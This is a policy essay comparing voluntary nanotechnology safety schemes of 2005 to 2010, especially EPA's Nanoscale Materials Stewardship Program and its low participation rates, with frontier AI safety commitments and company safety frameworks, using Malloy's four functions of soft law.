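# What voluntary nanotechnology codes teach about frontier AI safety commitments

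## The voluntary rules for nanomaterials and for frontier AI

Voluntary safety rules are promises that companies make about a technology before any law compels them to. Nanotechnology, the making of materials with structures a few billionths of a metre across, had such rules between about 2005 and 2010. Governments in Britain and the United States invited manufacturers to report what they knew about their materials, while companies, retailers and campaign groups wrote codes of conduct. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI systems have made similar promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, to publish what they will do if they find any and, in the extreme case, to stop. The main nanotechnology schemes have ended, and scholars and officials have recorded who joined them and what resulted. This record is useful for assessing the AI commitments, although differences between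 the two technologies limit the comparison.

### Soft law and binding rules

Lawyers call rules of this kind soft law. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations which governments cannot directly enforce. These include private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines, certification schemes and voluntary programmes. No official can punish a company merely for breaking a code of conduct. Hard law consists of binding rules that a court or public authority can enforce. The director of an Arizona State University law centre listed statutes, regulations, executive orders, court decisions and local ordinances as examples in an interview for ASU News, *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021).

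The boundary of soft law is less clear than the definition suggests. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) places rules on a continuum from hard law through soft law to political undertakings and then to no obligation at all. A rule can be soft because its drafters phrased it as a recommendation, or because the body that adopted it has no power to bind anyone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had legal powers to demand information about chemicals when it chose to request it on a voluntary basis, whereas a trade association that writes a code has no such powers. Some soft law comes close to hard law. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, lets a company use its logo only if the company follows its rules on forest management, which gives companies that want the logo a reason to comply.

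Governments turn to soft law mostly because binding rules are slow to write and hard to draft for a technology that keeps changing. Abbott and colleagues point out that nanotechnology had no settled definition, new products kept arriving, and there were large gaps in the data on health risks. Marchant makes much the same case for AI, noting that its uses cross industries and agencies, it develops faster than regulators can write rules, and no government is keen to hold back its own companies in an international race. He calls soft law a second-best solution, and often the only one available at the start.

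### Engineered nanomaterials and the missing data

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size a substance may behave quite differently than it does in bulk. Labmate Online's *The Responsible NanoCode* attributes this to small particles having far more surface for their mass, and to quantum effects that begin to change physical properties towards the lower end of the range.

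Smaller particles have more surface per gram. A sphere of diameter d and density ρ has a surface of πd² and a mass of ρπd³/6, so its surface per unit of mass is 6/(ρd), which doubles when the diameter is halved. A gram of powder with grains 10 nanometres across therefore has a thousand times the surface of a gram with grains 10 micrometres across, though the two are chemically the same.

Solids interact with their surroundings largely at the surface, and much of the commercial value of nanomaterials comes from their large surface area for their weight. By 2006 manufacturers were using them in some sunscreens, paints, diesel additives and clothing, according to Nanowerk's *UK launches reporting scheme to address nanotechnology uncertainties* (2006). The same property also worried people. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Response to CST two-year review of progress on Government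 actions* (2006) repeated the concern that such particles can be more toxic per unit of mass than larger particles of the same chemical. If harm depends more on surface area than on weight, the safe dose in milligrams for a coarse powder may be no guide to the safe dose for a fine one.

None of this shows that a given nanomaterial is dangerous. To find that out, a regulator needs to know the hazard (what the material does to a body or an ecosystem) and the exposure (how much of it gets there). EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) explains that a risk assessment combines the two. At that point, EPA officials did not have enough information to do one properly.

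When Britain's environment department, Defra, consulted on a voluntary reporting scheme, it too had very little evidence about the risks, and conceded that it therefore could not easily tell whether existing regulations covered them (Defra 2006). Several respondents warned that many suitable measuring techniques did not yet exist, and that laboratories had not standardised the ones they used, which would make results hard to compare. There was also no settled definition of a nanomaterial. Defra chose to cover "free" materials, meaning those not locked inside a solid, with at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. That is twice the usual upper limit, and it leaves out thin films, which are nanoscale in only one dimension.

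American law also had a gap for nanoscale versions of existing chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US statute on industrial chemicals, generally requires a manufacturer to notify EPA before making a new chemical. But if a chemical was already on EPA's inventory, the agency did not treat a version of it as new because of small size alone. Some commenters wanted physical characteristics to count. EPA recorded their objection but kept its approach in *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), the notice that launched its own voluntary scheme. So a company could begin selling a nanoscale version of a familiar substance without this notification, and EPA had no good list of the companies doing so.

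Campaign groups asked Defra to stop the release of free nanomaterials into the environment until there was a way to assess them, and several respondents wanted reporting to be compulsory from the start. Defra answered that it lacked the evidence to justify compulsory reporting, which was the evidence the voluntary scheme was supposed to collect.

### The nanotechnology instruments

The main voluntary instruments came within about two years of one another.

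- September 2006: Defra opened the Voluntary Reporting Scheme (the UK reporting scheme), and Nanowerk carried the announcement. For two years it invited companies, universities and others to send in data they already held on their nanomaterials, with no minimum quantity and no duty to fill in the whole form.
- June 2007: The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published the Nano Risk Framework. It is a six-step procedure by which a company describes a material, follows it from production to disposal, evaluates the risks, chooses how to manage them, records its decision and later reviews it.
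- January 2008: EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (the Stewardship Program), with a Basic part for existing data and an In-Depth part for new tests.
- February 2008: The European Commission's *Code of Conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2008) gave governments, funders, employers and researchers a set of guidelines to apply alongside existing regulations. Its seven principles include precaution, sustainability and accountability.
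- 2008: The association of Switzerland's largest retailers adopted a code under which its members require safety data from their suppliers and tell shoppers which products contain nanomaterials.
- October 2008: Four British organisations launched the Responsible NanoCode, a set of seven principles for businesses, on matters from board accountability to worker safety. A company that signed up would either follow each principle or explain why it had not.

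Individual companies also wrote codes. *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices* (Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini, 2010) describes two contrasting codes from German chemical firms. BASF pledged to market a product only if it could guarantee the product's safety on the basis of all available scientific information, a large promise that is hard to check. Bayer's code gives practical instructions for handling nanomaterials as pastes or granules where possible and working in closed systems or, where that is impractical, using extraction and filters.

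An unusual mix of organizations founded the Responsible NanoCode. The Royal Society's *'Responsible NanoCode' for business to be developed* (2007) listed them as the Royal Society itself, the asset manager Insight Investment, the Nanotechnology Industries Association and a government-backed network for sharing technical knowledge. To avoid conflicts of interest, they turned down money from firms with a commercial stake in nanotechnology. They left out specific standards that an auditor could apply. They intended the code for a transitional period, while governments worked out what regulation was needed.

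### How the Stewardship Program worked

EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary scheme in June 2005 and published the final design on 28 January 2008, so preparation took longer than the two years planned for the programme. Under the Basic Program, EPA invited anyone who made, imported, processed or used nanomaterials to report what they knew, or could reasonably find out, about each material's physical and chemical properties, hazards, uses and likely exposures, and about the precautions they took. Participants did not have to run new tests. EPA offered a form modelled on the one for new chemicals, but companies could ignore it or leave parts of it blank. The agency set a six-month target for submissions after commenters warned that participants in voluntary schemes often wait until near the end.

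Under the more ambitious In-Depth Program, one or more companies would sponsor a representative material and agree with EPA on a plan to generate new data about it. The plan might cover the material's toxicity, what happens to it in the environment, how much of it workers are exposed to, and whether protective equipment works. EPA estimated the yearly burden at about 154 hours for a basic response and 2,500 hours for an in-depth one.

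Companies got little in return. EPA would thank them by name on its website, unless they objected, and might give them feedback on their data. They could mark information as confidential business information, which EPA would protect as if they had filed it under TSCA. Two commenters asked EPA to let a company notify it of a new chemical without penalty if the company discovered, through taking part, that it should already have done so. Several others wanted participants to be exempt from any later reporting rules on nanomaterials. EPA replied that joining would not exempt anyone from TSCA.

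EPA still put some pressure on companies by announcing that the data it received in the first six months would be a factor in deciding whether to use its legal powers to gather information. Some commenters thought it should have used those powers from the start, and others wanted rules and the voluntary programme to run side by side. EPA promised an interim report after about a year and a fuller evaluation after two. When it closed the programme in December 2009, 31 companies had joined the Basic part and only four the In-Depth part. EPA then turned to its powers under TSCA.

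### The frontier AI commitments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nanomaterials are defined by a fixed unit of length, but the AI frontier moves, so a model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next. The concern is that such a model might be able to break into computer systems, act outside its developers' control, or help someone make a biological weapon. As with nanomaterials in 2005, companies hold much of the relevant information, because they have the model months before anyone else does.

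Voluntary rules for AI are older than the frontier commitments. In early 2019, Marchant listed the 23 principles that researchers had agreed at a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, a series of ethical standards that the engineering society IEEE was preparing, and statements of principle from Google, Microsoft and IBM. He complained that most of their provisions were very general, though he thought some vagueness was unavoidable. The commitments made after 2023 cover fewer companies and are more specific about what those companies should do.

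The White House announced the first set of voluntary commitments for frontier AI on 21 July 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to have internal and external testers probe their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to guard the models against theft, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Other companies signed later, and Apple became the 16th in July 2024.

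On 30 October 2023 the G7 group of large democracies published the Hiroshima code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. They include testing systems before and after release and marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. The code had no reporting arrangement until February 2025, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added one. Companies answer a common set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

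The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in between, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, with 16 companies as the first signatories. These commitments go further than the others because they cover what a company should do when a test reveals a serious risk. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them.

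The rest of the Seoul text concerns accountability and openness. Signatories agreed to assign internal responsibility for these promises, fund the work, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to be open about how they carry out the promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Governments supplied the outline, but each company chooses its own thresholds, consulting outsiders such as its home government where it thinks that appropriate. The text does not require any public authority to approve the result.

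The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is closer to binding law. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security calls for the makers of the most capable models to write a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the signatories.

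### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit. The commitments made there extended the practice to other companies. A framework typically names the areas of concern, defines one or more levels of capability in each, describes the tests, sets safeguards for each level, and names the people inside the company who decide.

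OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It sets two capability levels in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that has reached High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

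OpenAI acted on the High threshold when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web, in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice to this degree, but it treated the system as High in biology as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards, including automatic monitoring of conversations for dangerous biological content. This is more than the nanotechnology codes offered, since few of them tied a particular finding to a particular response. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. It can also rewrite the document, and the April 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

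Scholars have already identified weaknesses in the voluntary nanotechnology rules. In *Counting on codes*, Bowman and Hodge (2009) examined five codes and found no explicit standards that an independent monitor could use and no sanctions for poor compliance, though they thought such codes could be effective in combination with government regulation. Three years later, Abbott and colleagues reviewed eleven instruments and found that many required little, few did much to promote their own use, and none had significant monitoring or strong incentives to comply. Most of the companies that EPA wanted in its programme also did not join. Frontier AI has far fewer developers, they are under much closer public attention, and their commitments are in some respects more precise. Which weaknesses of the nanotechnology rules should we still expect in the AI commitments?

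## What voluntary rules are meant to do

We need to know what a voluntary scheme was for before we can judge whether it worked. Thirty-one companies joined the Basic part of EPA's Stewardship Program. If EPA wanted to know who was making nanomaterials in the United States, and how safely, 31 answers left most of that unknown. But 31 may have been enough if EPA mainly wanted to test a reporting form before making it compulsory.

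In *Soft Law and Nanotechnology* (2012), Timothy Malloy sorts soft law by purpose. He thinks an instrument's form is a poor guide, because companies, campaign groups and governments can all issue codes of conduct or product labels, and these can serve quite different purposes. His four functions are precursive, normative, directive and complementary. One scheme can serve several of them, or move from one to another over time.

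### Malloy's four functions

Precursive soft law lays the groundwork for later binding rules. Malloy's main examples are the Stewardship Program and the UK reporting scheme, through which regulators tried to collect the data they would need to write rules. Precursive soft law can also try out a method. DuPont and Environmental Defense hoped their Nano Risk Framework would serve as a practical model for government policy. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, worked with volunteer companies to develop recommended exposure limits for particular nanomaterials, partly for use by the agency that writes workplace safety rules.

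A regulator collecting data about the whole market needs most companies to take part, or at least a fair sample of them. A trial of a method needs far fewer. As Malloy points out, many environmental regulations take the best existing industrial practice as their reference point, and a few firms can show that a practice is feasible. He expected more from trials than from data collection. Companies have strong reasons to keep safety information to themselves, and sometimes not to produce it at all, and many nanotechnology firms were start-ups with little money or expertise to spare for safety. NIOSH seems to have obtained useful data by visiting individual companies and offering them technical help, but such visits are expensive and reach few companies.

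Malloy calls a voluntary scheme precursive only if its designers expected it to contribute to formal law, so a voluntary rule that ends up in a statute does not necessarily qualify. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes two American schemes that illustrate the distinction. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights as a voluntary code and announced that it would work with Congress to turn it into law, but the draft bill of 2015 found no sponsors. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST began in 2014 as voluntary guidance, and Congress kept it voluntary that year, but by 2017 the White House was requiring federal agencies to use it. In Malloy's terms, the privacy code was precursive even though it failed to become law. The cybersecurity framework did become mandatory for federal agencies,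 but it was precursive only if its designers had expected it to contribute to formal law.

The normative function is to change how companies behave now by forming or strengthening social norms. A social norm is a standard of conduct that a group maintains through guilt or the disapproval of other members, without legal penalties. Malloy describes three ways a rule can help. It can spread a norm or create a new one, as some scholars believe seat-belt laws did. It can embolden people who already hold the norm, such as a non-smoker who finally complains to a smoker on the beach. Or it can supply information that leads people to apply a norm they already hold. For example, a parent who never wanted to harm their children may stop smoking near them after learning from a smoking ban that the government takes second-hand smoke seriously.

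Malloy's nanotechnology examples include the Swiss retailers' code, the Responsible NanoCode and NIOSH's guidance on safe handling. He also lists the Nano Risk Framework again, because it was meant to promote responsible development as well as to influence policy. The NanoCode was a stopgap until regulation arrived, but that is different from helping to write the regulation, and Malloy treats the code as normative.

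A normative scheme succeeds if companies, including those that never signed, handle their materials more carefully than they otherwise would. The number of signatures is therefore a weak measure of success. Malloy expected norms to work best in small groups whose members can see what the others are doing, and he thought companies would resist norms from a regulator they saw as an adversary. He was also doubtful about vague norms. Suppose a code tells a firm to protect its workers, and an environmental manager believes that following it strictly would delay a new product. Because the code is vague, the manager will tend to read it in a way that avoids the delay. A code can strengthen a firm's safety staff by giving them an outside authority to cite, but their colleagues can always reply that it is voluntary.

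Soft law has a directive function when a company gains a benefit by meeting a standard and loses the benefit if it stops. Certification is the usual case. A factory can get a certificate under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and an outside body can withdraw the certificate. Malloy's nanotechnology example is CENARIOS, a certification programme created by a consulting firm and a technical services firm. The Stewardship Program did not work this way because it hardly set a standard for participants to meet.

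A directive scheme succeeds only if the companies that hold the benefit meet the standard and those that fall short lose it. Malloy notes that companies rarely lose an ISO 14001 certificate and need not disclose their audits, whereas the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, an American programme, commonly removes certification and publishes compliance records. He cites a 2008 review by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, which found that firms in certified environmental programmes improved more than firms that monitored themselves. But on average the certified firms did only marginally better than firms in no programme.

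Finally, complementary soft law helps people carry out a law that already exists. For example, agencies issue guidance on how they read a statute or train the companies it covers. Malloy gives no nanotechnology example, though he expected such help to be valuable once there were nanotechnology laws to implement. Complementary soft law succeeds if companies find the law easier to understand and obey. Low participation matters less than in the other cases, because the law still binds companies that ignore the guidance.

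### Sorting the AI instruments

Malloy did not discuss AI, so applying his categories to it extends his work, and some of the placements are open to dispute.

Most voluntary rules for AI are normative. Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 AI soft law programmes published worldwide by the end of 2019. According to *Soft law 2.0*, their summary on the OECD's AI policy site, 79% were statements of principle, recommendations or strategies, and only 2.5% were certification schemes or voluntary programmes. The frontier commitments came later, but the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments are also mainly normative. They describe how a responsible developer behaves but specify no consequence for a company that behaves otherwise.

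By Malloy's criteria, these commitments have better prospects than the nanotechnology codes did. Sixteen companies initially signed at Seoul, few enough to watch one another, and published safety frameworks let each company see what its rivals have promised. But companies still make the important decisions internally, such as how hard to test a model and whether a result crosses a threshold. The launch-date problem also remains. OpenAI's capability thresholds are fairly specific, but its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk leaves room for interpretation when a release is due.

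Directive instruments exist for AI, though not among the main frontier commitments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Eticas Certified AI as an example of a certification programme. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* describes another instrument, ISO/IEC 42001, as the first international standard for AI management systems. A management standard covers how an organisation is run, so a company could meet it and still release a dangerous model.

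The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is complementary, because it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It is also partly directive, because a signatory that disregards the code loses this convenient way to do so.

Clearly precursive AI instruments are harder to find. One candidate is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Liu explains that it set up a framework under which companies may submit an unreleased frontier model for government assessment up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Liu thinks this should be the first stage of binding regulation, and reports that people in the policy world immediately called on Congress to make the reviews mandatory. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the order explicitly withholds authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.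 Its designers therefore seem unlikely to have expected it to contribute to a licensing law.

The reviews could still contribute to some other law, because the officials who carry them out will learn how to test models. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether this is happening. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August. The government can still gather information under this secrecy, but the secrecy defeats the normative purpose, since other developers cannot adopt a standard they have not read.

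Safety frameworks are the hardest case to classify. No law required the first ones, and the Seoul commitments turned one company's practice into something the group expected, which is the normative function. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Even so, under Malloy's definition, the early frameworks were precursive only if the companies that wrote them expected them to contribute to law. A company that wrote its framework partly as a model for legislators gave it both functions from the start, as DuPont and Environmental Defense did with theirs. A framework written purely to govern a company's own models was normative, even though the practice later became a legal requirement.

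This affects how we should judge a framework. A threshold that is too lax is a serious defect if the framework is meant to change what companies do with dangerous models. But if it is meant to show legislators what a workable framework contains, they can learn something even from a lax threshold, provided they notice that it is lax. Soft law still has a role in this area after California's law. Developers must have a framework, but they still choose much of its content, so voluntary guidance on writing a good one now complements the law.

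Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen give soft law broader purposes than Malloy does. Their *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* (2023) lists tasks for the international governance of AI, such as encouraging dialogue between countries, researching risks and setting common expectations. They note that soft law can come before a treaty, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, but they care less about whether a treaty follows than about whether governments, companies and others work together in the meantime. Dialogue is worth having, but it is a very easy test for a voluntary scheme to pass, since almost any summit will produce some.

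### The pacing problem and the case for a second best

We can use Malloy's functions to judge a voluntary scheme, but not to decide whether to prefer one to a statute. The usual argument for soft law starts from the pacing problem, which is that some technologies develop faster than governments can make laws about them. Marchant argues that AI has a severe pacing problem, and that many of its risks, from biased algorithms to human extinction, fall outside the remit of any existing agency. Organisations can adopt and revise soft law without formal rulemaking, and several can try different approaches at once. Soft law can also apply across borders and address any concern, whereas an agency has only the powers that a legislature gave it.

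Soft law can be fast, but its speed seems to depend a good deal on how many people the drafters consult. EPA took a long time to prepare the Stewardship Program, even though it was not writing binding rules. The White House finalised its testing framework within three months of the 2026 order.

Marchant also predicted in 2019 that there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless a disaster provoked it. He was right about the United States, where Pasqua finds a patchwork of federal guidance and state laws. But the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without a disaster prompting it, which suggests that the pacing problem depends partly on political will.

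In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant used nanotechnology to show how long binding rules can take. He recalled people insisting fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern it, and wrote that the United States still had no law specific to nanomaterials. He overlooked a 2017 EPA rule under TSCA that required companies to report information about them. But that rule came twelve years after EPA's first public meeting on a voluntary scheme, so his point about delay largely holds.

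Marchant acknowledges that soft law has defects. Irresponsible companies stay out of the codes that responsible ones join. Some organisations use a code to give the impression that they are dealing with a problem when they are not. The language is often so vague that nobody can measure compliance. Marchant argues that these defects arise because governments cannot enforce soft law directly, though he thinks insurers, research funders and others could enforce some of it indirectly.

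He also worries that soft law does less than government regulation to reassure the public. This may be less of a disadvantage than it was, because people who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI may not find its rules reassuring either. Liu cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center report in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

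The number of codes is also a problem. By 2019 there were already so many AI codes and principles that a company would have struggled to tell which ones overlapped or conflicted. Marchant and Wendell Wallach proposed a coordinating committee to keep track of them. Seven years later, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* still describes the field as overlapping and fragmented, with rival schemes competing for market share.

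How much these defects matter depends on the scheme's purpose. If the irresponsible companies stay out, a scheme for collecting data will give the regulator a misleadingly good picture of the industry, but guidance on an existing law can still work without them. Vagueness is a minor problem in a code of conduct, but it makes a certification scheme nearly unworkable because someone has to decide who has failed.

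### What scholars drew from nanotechnology for AI

In 2020 the law journal *Jurimetrics* published a special issue on lessons for AI from older technologies. Marchant's centre at Arizona State University led the work, and ASU News reports that a grant from the Charles Koch Foundation funded it. Diana Bowman wrote the study of nanotechnology, and the other three studies covered the life sciences, environmental technologies, and information and communication technologies. Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020) then drew on all four studies in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* to examine what had led organisations to put soft law into practice.

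The project's main lesson from this history was about incentives. In the introduction to a later special issue, funded by the same foundation, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) say that the earlier cases helped them identify the incentives that make soft law succeed. They urge organisations not to spend resources on programmes that nobody intends to implement. Cary Coglianese, who wrote the environmental study in *Jurimetrics*, found much to like in soft law but warned decision makers about its limitations, according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021).

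The researchers then turned to AI and compiled the database of 634 programmes. Marchant told the Carnegie Council that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. He and Gutierrez proposed a remedy called "Soft Law 2.0", which is also the title of their article (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023). Under this approach, whoever writes a voluntary programme should build in, from the beginning, both a reason for companies to comply and a means of carrying out the programme. According to the project's summary, the reason might be the wish to avoid stricter laws, or access to something a company needs, such as insurance. The means can be internal, such as staff training, a budget or a responsible committee, or external, such as verification by a third party.

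In Malloy's vocabulary, this is largely a proposal to make normative soft law more directive. The Seoul commitments go part of the way. They include internal mechanisms such as assigned responsibility and funding, but much less that would let an outsider check whether a company had done what it said. Soft Law 2.0 is sensible advice, but it depends on a programme's designers wanting the programme to be effective. A company that adopts principles only to protect its reputation has no reason to follow it.

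### Doubts about soft law for AI

Not everyone accepts that a second-best solution is good enough for AI. Ryan Calo's contribution to Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is titled "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law", which suggests that soft law keeps moving without making progress. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on possible legal frameworks for AI in Europe, acknowledges that soft law is flexible and quick but says self-regulation should not replace the duty of states to protect people's rights.

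Pasqua makes this objection more concrete. A code can recommend fairness and privacy, but only binding law can prohibit an abusive use of AI and give the victims a remedy. An ethical charter also cannot settle who is criminally liable when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Soft law cannot do these things however well it is designed, because they require the power of a court. Pasqua still thinks soft law is useful for testing ideas before legislators adopt them, and he traces some of the AI Act's requirements back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019.

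Tracy Pearl, writing in a recent volume of the *Dickinson Law Review*, takes the other side. She lists six obstacles to regulating AI in the United States, including political gridlock, policymakers' lack of expertise and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. She concludes that effective regulation is unlikely in the near term and proposes an International Council on AI Risk, in which governments, companies and others would set global standards. But some of these obstacles also apply to soft law. Pearl concedes that industry may come to dominate a voluntary body, a danger much like capture. And even if American regulation is unlikely to work soon, voluntary standards may not work either.

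The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since many advocates of soft law regard it as temporary. In a companion introduction, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael call it an interim solution that does not diminish the need for regulation, and Liu says it was never meant to be permanent. The two camps disagree mostly about what happens in the interim. Marchant compares a voluntary code with having no rules at all, and by that standard even a weak code is an improvement. A code compares less well if a binding law would have arrived sooner without it.

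## Who joins a voluntary programme

An interim code does little if the companies it addresses stay out. The usual measure is the participation rate, the share of a programme's intended participants who join. Organisers can easily count the participants, but they often have to estimate how many others could have joined. EPA had this difficulty with the Stewardship Program, which it set up partly because it did not know who was making nanomaterials.

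By 8 December 2008, a little over ten months after the launch, 29 companies and trade associations had sent EPA information on 123 nanomaterials. Those 29 were between 3% and 19% of the companies that might have joined, depending on how we define that group.

### Counting companies

EPA's staff had approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by telephone and in person. Dividing the 29 participants by 150 companies gives a participation rate of about 19%. This is slightly too high, because two of the 29 were trade associations. The rate mostly shows how well EPA's invitations worked, because EPA chose whom to approach and the calculation leaves out any company it had never heard of.

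EPA had also made a forecast. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* (2007), which estimated the paperwork the programme would create, started from a figure of 1,455 companies involved in nanotechnology worldwide in 2005. About 42% of them made or applied nanomaterials, or roughly 600 firms. Another source suggested that 80% of nanotechnology manufacturers were small businesses with fewer than 20 staff, so EPA assumed 120 large companies and 480 small ones. It then supposed that half of the large companies and a quarter of the small ones would take part:

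0.50 × 120 + 0.25 × 480 = 60 + 120 = 180 companies

With two materials from each large company and one from each small company, EPA expected 240 submissions over three years.

The 29 participants were 16% of the 180 that EPA had forecast. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010), a report by the congressional audit office, gives a final count of 31 companies and 132 nanomaterials, and 31 companies is still only 17% of the forecast. But the forecast was a poor basis for judging turnout. EPA had applied a worldwide total to an American programme, and some of the 600 firms made drugs, cosmetics or other products that TSCA does not cover. EPA explained why large companies would be more likely to join, but not how it had arrived at 50% and 25%. One commenter warned that the forecast might be too high and that EPA should not judge the programme by it. EPA conceded that it might be an overestimate but kept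 it because nobody had offered a better one.

The 180 was also only the number of companies EPA hoped to attract, so 16% shows how far the programme fell short of that hope. To find the share of the industry that joined, we should divide by the 600 firms, which gives about 5%. *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research* (Schmidt 2009) cites an estimate from the market analysts Lux Research that up to 1,000 companies could be making or using nanomaterials, which would put the share at about 3%.

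The programme looks much better if we count materials instead of participants. EPA expected 144 submissions in the first year, each covering one substance, and it had received 123 within ten months. However, according to its list of participants, roughly half of these came from a single company, Strem Chemicals, which reported much of its catalogue, including dozens of variants of gold, platinum, cobalt and other particles. The remaining participants reported about two materials each. A regulator who saw only the total might have overestimated the industry's response.

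### Counting chemicals and materials

In its interim report, EPA also examined how much of the market the submissions covered, and to do this it distinguished chemicals from nanomaterials. A chemical has a particular molecular identity, but it can take the form of many nanomaterials. For example, 10-nanometre and 20-nanometre particles of rutile titanium dioxide (one crystal form of the compound) are two nanomaterials but one chemical.

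No complete list of either existed, so EPA built one from two databases. The first was a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale, kept by the website Nanowerk, with 2,084 entries. EPA removed materials that were outside the programme's scope or that it would treat as new chemicals, which left 1,332 materials based on 199 chemicals. It counted a chemical as commercially relevant if the catalogue listed at least five commercial forms of it. The second was an inventory of 606 consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. EPA could identify a nanomaterial, at least roughly, in 467 of them, and it counted a chemical as commercially relevant if it was in at least one product.

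When EPA combined these lists with the submissions, it had 91 commercially relevant chemicals. Participants reported 28 of them, or 31%. For 13 of those 28 they described only research and development, so the submissions showed commercial production of 15 chemicals, or 16% of the 91. EPA estimated that participants had left out about 90% of the different nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

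| What is counted | Joined or reported | The whole | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that EPA approached | 29 | over 150 | about 19% at most |
| Companies that EPA expected to join | 29 | 180 | 16% |
| Companies making or applying nanomaterials (EPA's estimate) | 29 | about 600 | 5% |
| Companies making or using nanomaterials (Lux Research) | 29 | up to 1,000 | 3% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, in any submission | 28 | 91 | 31% |
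| Commercially relevant chemicals, reported as in commercial production | 15 | 91 | 16% |
| Nanomaterials likely to be on the market | – | – | about 10% |

The market baselines have serious limits, most of which EPA acknowledged. Nanowerk did not separate research materials from commercial ones or check what suppliers told it. The Wilson Center relied on manufacturers' claims, so it could include a product that contained no nanomaterial and miss one whose maker did not disclose it. Both sources covered products that TSCA does not regulate, and EPA counted foreign suppliers because Americans might import from them. These choices tend to make the estimated total too large and the participation rate too low. On the other hand, Nanowerk's catalogue omitted some kinds of material, such as nanoclays. EPA chose the threshold of five commercial forms itself and asked for comments on it.

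The 91 chemicals also exclude carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that EPA treated as new chemicals. Several participants had reported nanotubes, and the comparison did not count those reports.

*Nano Confessions*, by Denison, a critic of the programme and a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, first put the market at more than 1,600 nanomaterials and then corrected this to more than 1,800, which makes the 123 submissions less than 7% of the total. The organisation's press release, as reported in EPOnline's *EDF* (2009), put the share at less than 10% of more than 1,000. Denison's larger figure is close to the sum of the materials EPA found in the two databases (1,332 and 566), though that sum would count some materials twice. The critics and EPA agreed that most of what EPA wanted to know about was missing, and the missing share was more than two-thirds even on the most favourable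 of these measures.

### The In-Depth Program and the UK scheme

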